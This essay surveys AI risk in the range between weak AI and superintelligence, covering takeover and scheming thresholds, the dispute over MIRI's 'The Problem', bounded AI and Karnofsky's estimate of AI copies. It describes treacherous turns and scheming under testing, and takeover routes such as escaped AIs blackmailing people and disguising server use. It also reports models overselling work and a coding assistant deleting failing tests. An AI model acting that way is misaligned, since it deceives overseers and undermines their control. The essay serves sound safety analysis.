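# AI between harmless and unstoppable: the capability levels, the safety measures that matter there, and how long the window may last

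## Why risk arguments tend to consider only weak AI and superintelligence

The middle regime of AI capability is the range in which AI systems can greatly help or badly harm people but could not reliably overpower humanity. Much of the best-known writing about AI risk deals instead with systems that are either too weak to do lasting damage or too powerful for anyone to stop. Among researchers who do consider the middle regime, some build their safety plans on it, while others expect it to be too narrow or too brief to rely on, or a poor guide to the more capable systems that follow.

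*Capability* is what an AI system can do when it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do. Stockfish, the top chess program, is highly capable at chess and incapable of anything else. A *misaligned AI* pursues aims its developers did not intend. A mild case is a coding assistant that deletes the tests its program fails instead of fixing the program. *Scheming* means hiding such aims from developers to gain power later. An AI would be scheming if it behaved well under testing only so that its developers would release it and give it wider access.

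*Takeover* means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against its will. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) retells an invented example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic, and only then improves itself into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's introductory essay, *The Problem* (2025), defines a *superintelligence* as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Such an AI might be as far ahead of people at designing weapons as the chess program Stockfish is at chess.

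In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. Historical examples are hard to find, and even a long lead in one weapon may not be enough. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of the book led by Katja Grace (2014), Joshua Fox proposed the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb as an example. Another participant answered that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that the destruction of a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group within it would have struggled to do the same.

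### The argument in premises

The argument that leaves out the middle regime runs roughly like this:

1. An AI is either weak or superintelligent, or it crosses from one to the other so fast that the crossing changes nothing.
2. A weak AI cannot do lasting harm, whatever its aims, so people can find its faults and correct them.
3. Nobody can stop or correct a superintelligence, so one with the wrong aims ends human control for good.
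4. Good behaviour in a weak AI is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.
5. **Therefore** everything depends on the preparation people make before the first superintelligence exists, and they get no trial run.

Few people would defend every line of this argument without qualification, but MIRI comes close. Its essay describes "passively safe" levels of capability at which many of the important problems do not naturally appear, and concludes that developers will have to solve those problems "on the first critical try". To show how quickly AI can move past human levels, the essay cites Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, and AIs may be able to redesign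 themselves. MIRI infers that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. That is a reasonable inference, but even a period as short as three years would give safety researchers a lot of time to work.

MIRI also thinks weak AI can cause harm. *The Problem* asks governments to build an "off switch" for frontier AI development, partly to deal with limited mishaps such as a cascade of bot-driven misinformation during a public health emergency. The essay mostly lacks an account of AI that is far more capable than those bots but still short of superintelligence. MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction without an aggressive policy response at more than 90 percent.

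The idea that good behaviour in a weak AI proves little owes much to Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* he described a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning and take control. He was criticising a tempting safety test in which developers keep an AI in a closed environment, watch it for a while, and release it if it behaves well. An AI with unfriendly aims could work out that good behaviour would get it released and act just as a friendly AI would, so developers could not tell the two apart by watching. Bostrom also imagined a society in which AI gets safer for years as it gets smarter, with driverless cars crashing less as they improve, and people wrongly conclude that this will always be so.

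The turn can happen without the AI having planned it. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy, and while it is weak it can do so only by doing good work. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Max Harms (2025) makes a similar point in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, where he suggests that AIs that clearly could not take over might not think about doing so, because such thoughts would not get them anything they want.

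If Bostrom is right, risk arguments can leave out the middle regime even if it is long, because ten years of capable AI that is hiding its aims would look to its developers just like ten years of aligned AI. But that requires a misaligned AI to hide its aims competently as soon as it has reason to. An AI that began scheming while still bad at it might reveal its aims. MIRI agrees that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators are relatively bad at it, and worries that observers will therefore decide the behaviour is nothing to fear. There is a separate dispute about whether lessons from AI that people can stop would hold for AI that they cannot.

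### The 2025 dispute over *The Problem*

MIRI put the essay *The Problem* on its website in February 2025, and it appeared on the forum LessWrong on 5 August. Rob Bensinger was its main writer, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe. Some of the sharpest criticism came from staff of Redwood Research, who share most of MIRI's worries. Redwood is a nonprofit known for research on *AI control*, which means getting useful work out of AIs that may be misaligned while preventing them from doing serious damage.

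The LessWrong version of *The Problem* stated that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human at it. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt commented that this was false so far for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing, coding and other tasks. A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbole and worked out that programs took about eight years to get from playing passably to beating everyone at Go, and about forty years at chess. But the defender argued that the jump can still be abrupt when measured from the point at which AI becomes useful. If a job requires recognising dogs in pictures with less than 10 percent error, for example, no program is good enough for years, and then one matches a skilled person and is at once far cheaper and faster.

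The defender then offered a milder version, in which humans usually cease to be able to compete within "just a handful of years", and asked whether the core point would still hold. A critic replied that this version substantially complicates the case for takeover. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before anything wildly superhuman, then superintelligence would arrive in a different world from today's, one where the importance of AI is far more obvious to everyone. Researchers could use human-level AIs for safety work, or study them to see when serious misalignment appears and which remedies work. They could also give these AIs the jobs they would not trust to a superintelligence. The critic thought human-level AIs would pose their own misalignment risk, but that people could probably control it.

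The defender asked whether a three-year window would change the takeaway. One critic replied that it makes the likelihood of takeover much harder to analyse, and that after the analysis takeover looks about three times less likely. The critic gave no calculation for this figure, so it is only a judgement. Another comment on the critics' side shows how such a judgement might be divided into parts. The commenter put the chance that AIs do not scheme in most contexts until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything at about 60 percent. The chance that this happens and that people also have a decent amount of time with such AIs and successfully hand safety research over to them was about 35 percent. On this view, the most likely good outcome passes through the middle regime.

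The main defence was that a short explainer need not raise a distinction that doesn't change its conclusion. One defender argued that introducing slow and fast progress, only to say that both probably end the same way, would waste readers' time, and that takeoff speed was not among the target audience's top objections. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, was not persuaded. He gave the example of someone who fears an invasion of the United States, does not know which coast it will hit, and recommends a larger army in either case. He said it would still be a mistake for that person to tell the public that the invasion will hit the East Coast, because this misstates what they expect and makes their case harder for others to assess. The defender replied that the situation was more like shouting about an invasion to an audience that knows no geography, and hearing a complaint that the West Coast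 would be moderately better.

The same defender's stronger point was that people who plan to use the window may be too confident about what it will look like. Their hopes (AIs that improve human reasoning, a breakthrough in understanding the internals of neural networks, weakly superhuman AIs that solve alignment) might all fail for related reasons, in which case adding up their separate chances overstates the total chance of success.

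The book prompted the same dispute in September. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), complained that it relies on a *fast takeoff*, a sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability at most intellectual tasks, but spends only two sentences of its introduction on the idea. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would go from village idiot to Einstein almost instantly. Collier replied that "we've had plenty of time in the intermediate zone". Kraus likewise found no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs past the point of no return.

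Harms replied that the argument needs no fast takeoff, and that the book's story deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much until humanity has already lost. Harms defended the claim that humanity gets only one attempt by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid spotted late. Engineers know a good deal about spacecraft, but they still get a single chance to deflect it. On this account, a long period with weaker AIs would help only as practice on related and probably easier problems. This is a better answer than saying that the audience would not care, because it addresses AI of intermediate capability and gives a reason why the conclusion holds there too. The reason is incomplete, however, because a single attempt can still have a good chance of success, depending on how useful the practice was.

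### When a missing case matters

An argument by cases is valid only if the cases cover every possibility. If a risk argument leaves out the middle regime, its claims about weak AI and superintelligence can all be true and its conclusion still false, because people might use the years in between to solve the problem. The omission is a harmless abbreviation if the author has good grounds for thinking that the conclusion also holds in the middle regime, and if those grounds don't depend on that regime never occurring.

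In a review of the book, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris described two assumptions that could fill the gap in the argument. One is that the world will be much like today's when superintelligence arrives. The other is that the world will be very different by then, but the differences won't affect the outcome. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky and Soares believed the second, but found almost no defence of it in the book. In the earlier thread, Shlegeris had called the essay's argument "kind of invalid", adding "kind of" because nobody offers a proof in a short piece on such a complicated subject.

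Leaving out the levels between weak AI and superintelligence weakens some conclusions more than others. It doesn't affect MIRI's claim that superintelligence built with today's methods, in today's world, would be a catastrophe, because that claim already assumes today's world. The case for great caution mostly holds too. Cutting MIRI's 90 percent to a third would still leave 30 percent, and the critic who listed the advantages of human-level AI still put the chance of takeover at about 35 percent and described the two bottom lines as not that different. The critics have the stronger case against the forecast of near-certain extinction, which also depends on the claim that several years alongside human-level AI would hardly improve the odds. Many informed readers doubt that claim.

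They may still be too hopeful that the middle period reduces the risk. In the comments on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, one reader drafted a paragraph the book could have included about the huge changes that AI short of superintelligence would bring and the uncertainty those changes create. Another liked the idea but expected the period to increase the danger on balance, because it would create economic momentum that makes AI development hard to halt later. If that is right, leaving out the middle period could make the risk look too small as easily as too large, which is one more reason to discuss it.

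### A middle in capability, not in time

The middle regime is easy to confuse with the "medium term", the period that Seth Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) placed between near-term and long-term AI. Baum listed six possible criteria for separating the periods: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. He settled on a mixture, in which near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment, and long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Baum hoped that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about distant ones would both find something important in the medium term, but acknowledged that it might be a "dead zone" of interest to neither.

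The date when an AI system is in use does not always indicate how capable it is. Baum pointed out that the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, is due to fly through the 2050s and could use targeting software from around 2020 for that whole period, while human-level AI might arrive much sooner. More importantly, the middle regime extends past human level, where Baum's medium term ends. It includes an AI that outperforms every human expert, as long as that AI could not reliably overpower humanity. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier called this "a pretty huge range of capabilities" and argued that no particular IQ makes a system capable of world domination, because so much depends on how people, and people working with other AIs, respond.

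Three questions remain about the middle regime: what bounds it, if its upper limit shifts with human defences as well as with AI; what people can do during it that they could not do before or after; and how long it will last. Even rough guesses about its length are wide. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander puts a 50% chance on less than ten years passing between human-level AI and a superintelligence able to produce a century's worth of technology in a year.

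## The three thresholds that bound the middle

Three levels of AI capability determine where the middle regime begins and ends, and how dangerous it is. The *usefulness threshold* is the level at which AI labour could greatly improve our ability to handle AI risk. An AI that labels parts of a neural network for a human researcher is probably below this threshold. One that can think of a safety experiment, run it, interpret the result and choose the next experiment is probably above it.

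The *takeover threshold* is the level at which AIs would have a realistic chance of taking over, given the countermeasures in place. *Countermeasures* are everything people do to limit what a hostile AI could achieve, from computer security to disease surveillance. The *scheming threshold* is the level at which AIs of a given kind would begin to scheme. It concerns what AIs want, and for some ways of building AI there may be no such level.

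The usefulness and takeover thresholds do not exactly match the edges of the middle regime. An AI that could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but was no good at safety research, would be in the middle regime but below the usefulness threshold. An AI with a one in ten chance of taking over is past the takeover threshold but still in the middle regime, because it could not reliably overpower humanity.

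### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes "AI for AI safety", which means using AI labour to get better at handling misalignment without waiting for human researchers to make a radical breakthrough. The labour could go into making more capable AIs safe, measuring how risky they are, or *capability restraint* (deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI). Carlsmith calls the zone between the usefulness and takeover thresholds the *sweet spot*. AIs there can radically improve people's performance at these tasks but have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with more than trivial probability.

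People may fail to get the work out of an AI that can do it, which Carlsmith treats as a separate problem. He also notes that each task may have its own sweet spot, since AIs might be able to help rivals negotiate an agreement before they can do alignment research.

He thinks the sweet spot is a natural place to use capability restraint, if people can only manage a limited amount of it. During a pause before the usefulness threshold, humans would do most of the work, and after the takeover threshold they would be working alongside AIs that could disempower everyone. But he isn't sure the amount is limited, because early slowdowns might make later ones easier by giving people practice and building coalitions. A plan to race to the edge of danger and then stop also gives people reason to doubt that the stop will happen.

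Carlsmith calls the range above the takeover threshold the "spicy zone". AIs there could disempower humanity, and people rely on them not to choose to. AI labour can still be useful in this zone, but developers need to have made enough progress on shaping what AIs want. Some parts of the zone are much worse than others. An AI with one route to power that is difficult and unlikely to work would need a strong desire for power to try it. An AI with many easy routes might take one on a fairly weak desire, and its scruples would have to rule out every route to prevent a takeover. It also matters whether a single AI could take over or thousands would have to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk focus too often on the extreme case, in which takeover is very easy and can be done in many ways.

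### What moves the takeover threshold

Testing an AI in isolation cannot show whether it has passed the takeover threshold, because that also depends on the world around it. An AI that is good at breaking into computers is less dangerous if other AIs have already found and fixed most of the flaws in the world's software. Carlsmith's other suggested defences include monitoring for rogue AIs, tools that detect manipulation, and cheap diagnostics and faster vaccine production against engineered diseases. Well-behaved AIs competing in the economy would also leave less money and influence for a rogue AI to gain, though he doubts that safety efforts should focus on this.

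The takeover threshold also depends on how much access people give AIs. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window would have to be far more capable to take over than one with administrator rights on its developer's servers. In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt gives three reasons: more capable AIs are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, people use them more and give them more freedom, and they are better at gaining power. He expects companies to run powerful AIs autonomously and at massive scale because doing so will be very productive. If so, the takeover threshold will tend to fall as AIs approach it, unless countermeasures improve quickly enough to compensate.

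Greenblatt also guesses how large the risk would be if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment. For AIs that triple the speed of AI research and development, he considers it about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of takeover. For AIs that speed it up tenfold, the figure is about 5 percent, and for AIs just able to automate it fully, 25 percent. He calls these numbers very uncertain. They combine the chance that the AIs are misaligned with the harm they could do, so they don't directly show where the takeover threshold lies. Still, on these estimates, the danger seems to rise steeply over a range of capability rather than at a single point, and the placement of the threshold depends on how small a chance of takeover counts as realistic.

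### An example with numbers

As an invented example, suppose capability runs from 0 to 100, with the usefulness threshold at 60 and the takeover threshold at 75. The sweet spot is then 15 points wide. If governments and companies raise the takeover threshold to 85 by securing their computers, watching for rogue AIs and improving disease surveillance, the sweet spot widens to 25 points, even though the AIs haven't changed.

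| Capability of the system | Takeover threshold at 75 | Takeover threshold at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Sweet spot | Sweet spot |
| 80 | Spicy zone | Sweet spot |
| 88 | Spicy zone | Spicy zone |

The system at 80 is in the sweet spot only because of the countermeasures, and Carlsmith acknowledges that relying on those is scary in its own way. If its developer lets it run the company's servers unsupervised, and this lowers the takeover threshold to 78, the system is back in the spicy zone without becoming more capable. The system at 88 is in the spicy zone either way. It might never do anything terrible, but people would be depending on it not wanting to.

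There may also be no sweet spot. If the usefulness threshold stays at 60 but the takeover threshold is 55, any AI that could greatly help with safety could also take over. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. Better countermeasures could still create a sweet spot, for example by raising the takeover threshold 10 points to 65. But people would have to build them without much help from AI, because no AI that was safe to use could greatly help yet.

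Even a wide sweet spot may do little good. AI progress might cross it too quickly, since 25 points could last many months or only a few. People might fail to get useful work out of the AIs. They might also not know they were in the sweet spot, because real AIs do not have a score out of 100.

### Scheming and the ability to take over

An AI's desire to take over and its ability to do so may emerge at different levels of capability. In the thread on *The Problem*, Shlegeris wrote that as AIs built with current methods get more powerful, they probably start plotting against people at some point, and their plots also become more of a problem. He saw no strong argument that these two changes should happen at very similar levels of capability, especially if developers are actively trying to prevent takeover. Individual humans, for example, are smart enough to plot against each other but generally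 not smart enough to overpower humanity.

If the takeover threshold stays at 85 but AIs begin to scheme at 40, they would spend a long stretch scheming against people but doing it badly. Developers would have a good chance of catching some of them, and could then change the training and see whether the scheming stopped. If scheming instead begins at 95, AIs between 85 and 95 could take over but would not be trying to, and developers could ask these very capable AIs how to keep the next generation from scheming. Shlegeris thought a large gap in either direction would improve people's chances, though he described his arguments as plausible and not very robust.

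The gap in the early case is less useful than it looks, because AIs may learn to hide their scheming well before they can take over. If they scheme from 40 and hide it reliably from 55, developers can study schemers only across those 15 points, and what they learn has to keep working for another 30, until AIs can take over. The schemers just below 55 would be the most like the dangerous ones, but also the hardest to catch. A change in training that seemed to stop their scheming might only have made them better at hiding it.

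The late case has a different weakness, which is that AIs can do bad work without scheming. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, skipped the trickier parts of large tasks and claimed to have finished. He did not think they were pursuing coherent misaligned goals, and he expected many of these faults to shrink within a year. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks human experts find hard to check, which include much of safety research. An AI at 90 that was not scheming might still produce safety research that looked good but was wrong.

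It would be worse if the two thresholds nearly coincided, for example if scheming began at 83. Almost no schemers would then be weak enough to study safely, and no AIs far above human level would be free of scheming. The thresholds might coincide because, as Harms suggested, AIs that clearly could not take over may have no reason to think about it. Scheming might then begin when takeover starts to look possible, and countermeasures would raise both thresholds together. But scheming would begin at a lower capability level if AIs overestimated their chances or were willing to gamble on poor ones.

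What counts as "nearly" depends partly on how fast AIs improve. A gap of ten points between the thresholds would be plenty if AIs took five years to cross it, but not much use if they took a month.

### How capable would the first schemers be?

Published estimates are few and rough. *How will we update about scheming?* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives about a 25 percent chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete are schemers. This is reasonably consistent with the 60 percent chance of late scheming given in the thread on *The Problem*.

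In his Redwood Research post on capability and risk, Greenblatt leaned towards scheming coming first. He expected serious misalignment to become plausible, meaning more than 5 percent likely, substantially before AIs had the capability and access to make the overall danger comparably large. He was less confident of this order if AIs keep reasoning in text that people can read. Serious misalignment might then become plausible only once AIs were already very capable and had wide access, but he thought the total risk would also be substantially lower.

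In an April 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that sloppy work was more likely than scheming to be the main problem around the time AI research becomes fully automated. He would worry much more about scheming if, before then, AIs began to reason in a form people cannot read or to keep long-term memories people cannot inspect, and he thought at least one of these was likely. At much higher levels of capability, he would be very worried about scheming regardless. The post also distinguishes "Easyland", where AIs are not scheming and there is no serious problem with sloppy work or cheating, from "Lurkville", where AIs are scheming and have not been caught. The two look alike from outside, but people could be confident they were in Easyland if they knew their AIs were not capable enough to scheme without getting caught. This is a good reason to want evidence from weaker systems.

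In a more detailed set of guesses, one forecaster gives a 56 percent chance that scheming emerges at all. If it does, the first schemers are most likely to be about as capable as a professional researcher (37 percent) or the best human (35 percent), with an 18 percent chance that they are weaker and a 10 percent chance that they are superhuman. The forecaster says the underlying numbers are based on "vibes". They also assume that developers quickly remove any scheming they catch, so that it arises only at about the level where AIs can get away with it. This assumption raises the estimated capability of the first schemers, and it may be too optimistic about developers.

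The same forecaster thinks the risk of scheming depends a lot on who is building the AI. If no weaker AI has schemed, the forecaster estimates the chance that scheming appears at the level of the best human at 10 percent in the more careful scenarios, 30 percent at a company with a small group of safety-minded staff and little wider support, and 70 percent at one where essentially nobody takes safety seriously. If these estimates are even roughly right, AI in general has no single scheming threshold, and a careless company could reach its own much sooner than a careful one.

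The forecaster equates the level of a professional researcher with the automation of AI research and development, the point at which Greenblatt put the risk without special precautions at 25 percent. Together, these guesses suggest that the first schemers may well be dangerous already, which is closer to the case where the thresholds nearly coincide than to the one where scheming appears early in weak systems. But two people's guesses are weak evidence, and neither person says exactly where the takeover threshold is.

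### Whether capability is one number

The scale from 0 to 100 and the simple model behind the sweet spot both treat capability as a single quantity. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) set out that model earlier. In this model, each developer has a *capability frontier*, the highest level it has reached so far, and a *safety range*, which runs up to the highest level it can deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

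The alignment researcher John Wentworth disliked this. He commented on Carlsmith's later essay that it had annoyed him when it came out, because it seemed to sort what people say about AI safety rather than the problems that future AIs will actually pose. When Carlsmith asked for specifics, Wentworth went through the model piece by piece.

He called the single number an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one for a toy model, as long as everyone remembers it is a toy. The safety range bothered him more. It could mean the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, the most capable one it could deploy safely given how badly people in real companies coordinate, or the most capable one it will in fact deploy without ending up dead. These could be very different. He also asked which developers' levels the model described, since these differ and humanity's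 survival depends on all of them. Finally, he saw no clear reason to track the frontier and the range separately instead of, for example, their average and the gap between them, because the two are not independent.

Carlsmith replied that he had already named several of these complications in his earlier essay, including that capability has many dimensions and that there are several developers. He had tried more complicated versions and decided against them. He found it natural to think that risk grows with frontier capability and that safety has to keep up. He thought the choice was partly a matter of taste and said he would welcome specific proposals for something better. He conceded that the essay might be too anchored on the existing debate, but asked what substantive points it had missed.

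This is a fair defence of a simple diagram, but a weaker one of using the thresholds to decide when to stop. Two AIs could both score 70, one because it is excellent at research and poor at hacking, and the other because it is the reverse. The first could be very useful for safety research and fairly safe to use, while the second could be little help and close to dangerous.

One careful developer cannot keep the world in the sweet spot alone. If it stops at 80 and a rival goes on to 88, the rival's AIs will be in the spicy zone. The takeover threshold depends partly on outside defences, which are the same for all developers' AIs, and partly on how much access each developer gives its own AIs.

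### Bounded AI

If capability has many dimensions, developers might try to build AIs that are strong in useful skills and weak in dangerous ones. Mateusz proposed this in early 2025, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, as an option in case people can neither slow AI down nor solve alignment in time. The proposal, which came out of work at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, describes a space with one dimension for each capability. Some combinations of skills are enough to deliver much of the hoped-for benefit of superintelligence, and some are enough to cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. Mateusz calls the region between these two boundaries the "Goldilocks Zone". It resembles Carlsmith's sweet spot, except that its lower boundary concerns benefits in general rather than handling AI risk in particular.

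A *bounded AI* could have large effects, but only in a chosen field and within set limits. Where its designers were unsure of those limits, they would also need to be able to notice trouble and interrupt the system in time. One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments on cells or miniature organs. It should not be good at persuading people or at the computer engineering needed to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a non-AI system would check each experiment for safety before it ran.

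The capability profile of the whole system matters, not just that of the model. Tools and the ability to act as an agent may add capabilities, while monitoring the model's reasoning may remove some. Mateusz discusses a stranger suggestion, which is to train a scientist AI entirely on Sumerian texts and let people talk to it only through a weaker AI that translates only medical research. If the scientist AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating anyone online, and unexplained Sumerian on the internet would be a clue to its location.

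There was some evidence that an AI can be strong in one skill and weak in another. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is very useful to biologists and will not cause an existential catastrophe by itself. OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. But the gaps in o1's abilities were accidental, and Mateusz did not know how long such gaps would last. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, which suggests a common core of general intelligence, although dyslexia or dyscalculia can weaken one area without affecting general intelligence.

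Similar ideas came earlier. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky proposed *Tool AI*, which would calculate and recommend but leave people to act, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Critics replied that AIs that act on their own are more useful, so people would be tempted to bend the rules. They added that a capable AI might itself find it useful to become more like an agent. More recently, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* argued for controllable AI tools that avoid combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and said they could provide almost everything people want from AI. Mateusz would allow an AI to act on its own within a narrow field, which may reduce the temptation to break the rules but does not remove it. A commenter on the post objected that many other developers would soon be able to build more powerful AI, and that one of them would do so.

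The hardest cases are fields where useful and harmful skills are nearly the same. Mateusz's list of forbidden capabilities for an AI that writes software includes the ability to insert backdoors deliberately, but it is hard to see how an excellent programmer could lack that ability. Mateusz also rules out using bounded AI to automate alignment research as a whole, because people do not understand the field well enough to set reliable limits, and would allow it only for parts of the work that people can check. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. So bounded AI might produce new drugs at an acceptable risk but leave undone much of the work that makes the sweet spot valuable.

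## How capable AI must be to overpower humanity

The upper edge of the middle regime, where AI could reliably overpower humanity, lies above the takeover threshold. Nobody knows how capable an AI at that edge would be. Proposals range from systems that are worse than people at many tasks to systems that could run the whole economy alone, and some writers doubt that capability alone determines any such edge. Writers also mean different things by "overpowering humanity."

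### What people would lose

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AIs will seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks whether people would lose theirs as a result. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. In *domination*, AIs have illegitimate control over what people do. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build good lives, including the ability to get food and shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Takeover is closest to disenfranchisement, and can happen without the other two. For example, people might keep most of Earth and live well there while AIs settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

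Bales distinguishes power *over* people from power *to* do things. Illegitimate power over people comes at their expense, but power to do things need not, since a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and the patients gain too. Bales thinks the two are confused in the argument that powerful AIs must mean powerless people because one party's gain in power is always another's loss. AIs are usually expected to seek power because it helps with almost any goal, but that reasoning is about power to do things, so something more has to happen before people lose out.

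AIs might, for example, want control over people to use their labour or stop them interfering. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone" (unrelated to Mateusz's), in which AIs are strong enough to control people but still need their work or fear their resistance. There may be no such zone. Even inside it, trade might serve the AIs better than force, because people would fight back and would have AIs of their own to help them. AIs might also take the resources that people need. That could happen at any level of capability above human control, but only if some AIs have goals of enormous scale, unlike an AI that only wants to give good advice on one share trade in the next minute.

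Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether powerful AI would radically disempower people. Four are about goals: some AIs pursue goals, some of those goals are very broad, people cannot make them compatible with human flourishing, and the goals give AIs reason to seek power. Three are about how AIs could get power: they are much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they outnumber people, and people voluntarily hand them a lot of power. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AIs gain power in ways that take it from others. The case doesn't need all ten. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest versions speculative and thinks the matter is unsettled.

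Claims about the means AI would use to overpower humanity are the most useful for estimating how capable it would have to be. Those means are skill, numbers and access, and the proposals differ mainly in which of these they rely on.

### Karnofsky's count of copies

In a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them. By defeat, he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He left aside why AIs would want to do this. He asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thought that anyone who would worry about them should worry about AIs too.

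His estimate uses a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. It counts basic arithmetic operations, and goes like this:

1. Training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run it for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 300 million years of work.

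The developer could use those years by running 300 million copies for one year. That number is equal to about 6 percent of the world's five billion working-age people, and is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. It assumes that the developer trains this system in one enormous run that costs far more than running the system, and that each copy does about as much work in a year as a person would. It also assumes that the developer still has the hardware, or the money to rent it, once training ends. A commenter questioned this last assumption, since a company might spend its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that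 investors who had risked money on a speculative project would probably invest as much again once it had worked.

The date and the training figure are outdated. In mid-2026 the research institute Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, with training runs growing about fivefold a year. Karnofsky's figure is 2,000 times larger, but at that rate developers would reach it in less than five years, around 2030. If human-level AI comes sooner, the same calculation gives far fewer copies. A training run the size of Grok 4's, combined with Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy, gives about 160,000 copies for a year. That is about the population of a small city, too few to overpower humanity by numbers alone.

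The assumption that copies of an AI will be cheap to run also looks weaker than it did in 2022, because many recent models do better by working through a problem at length before answering. The first AIs to match top experts might therefore be expensive to run, and so scarce. *Counting AGIs* (2024) points out that if there are very few of them at first, human effort might still account for most further progress in AI.

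On the other hand, AI companies now have much more hardware than one training run uses. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* collection estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Those chips belong to many owners, and the agents would be only as good as the models. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million, by comparing the text AIs process in a day with how much a person reads, thinks and writes. That figure covers only tasks AI could already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. In thinking time, that equals 50 million people. Karnofsky's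 total may therefore still be right to within a factor of ten, although his reasoning has held up less well.

### Whether the copies would win

Having many copies would not help AIs much if people could switch them off, but Karnofsky expected AIs to find servers that were safe from shutdown. They might recruit or blackmail people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. From there they could earn money, develop weapons and break into other computers. Keeping the number of copies low would not solve the problem, because an escaped AI could rent spare computing power and multiply. Karnofsky used the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe this situation.

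Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs would coordinate is probably the weakest part of his argument. His example has one system and its copies, but several companies now run many different models. One commenter suggested that even slightly different goals might stop powerful AIs from cooperating. Karnofsky agreed that it was unclear whether they would cooperate, but thought there was a reasonable chance that AIs made by very similar methods would share many goals, or would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. He also compared takeover to a revolution, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning. The commenter replied that revolutions divide people, while an AI takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, so people would have more reason to unite.

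Karnofsky makes a good case that human-level AIs could pass the takeover threshold if there are many of them and they act together. Whether they would reliably win is less clear, because people would still have most of the weapons and physically control the hardware, at least at first.

### The weakest AI that could take over

The weakest AI that could overpower humanity, called a *minimum viable takeover AI*, might be worse than people at many mental tasks and far better at others, as language models already are. For instance, it might be able to break into almost any computer but lose track of long plans.

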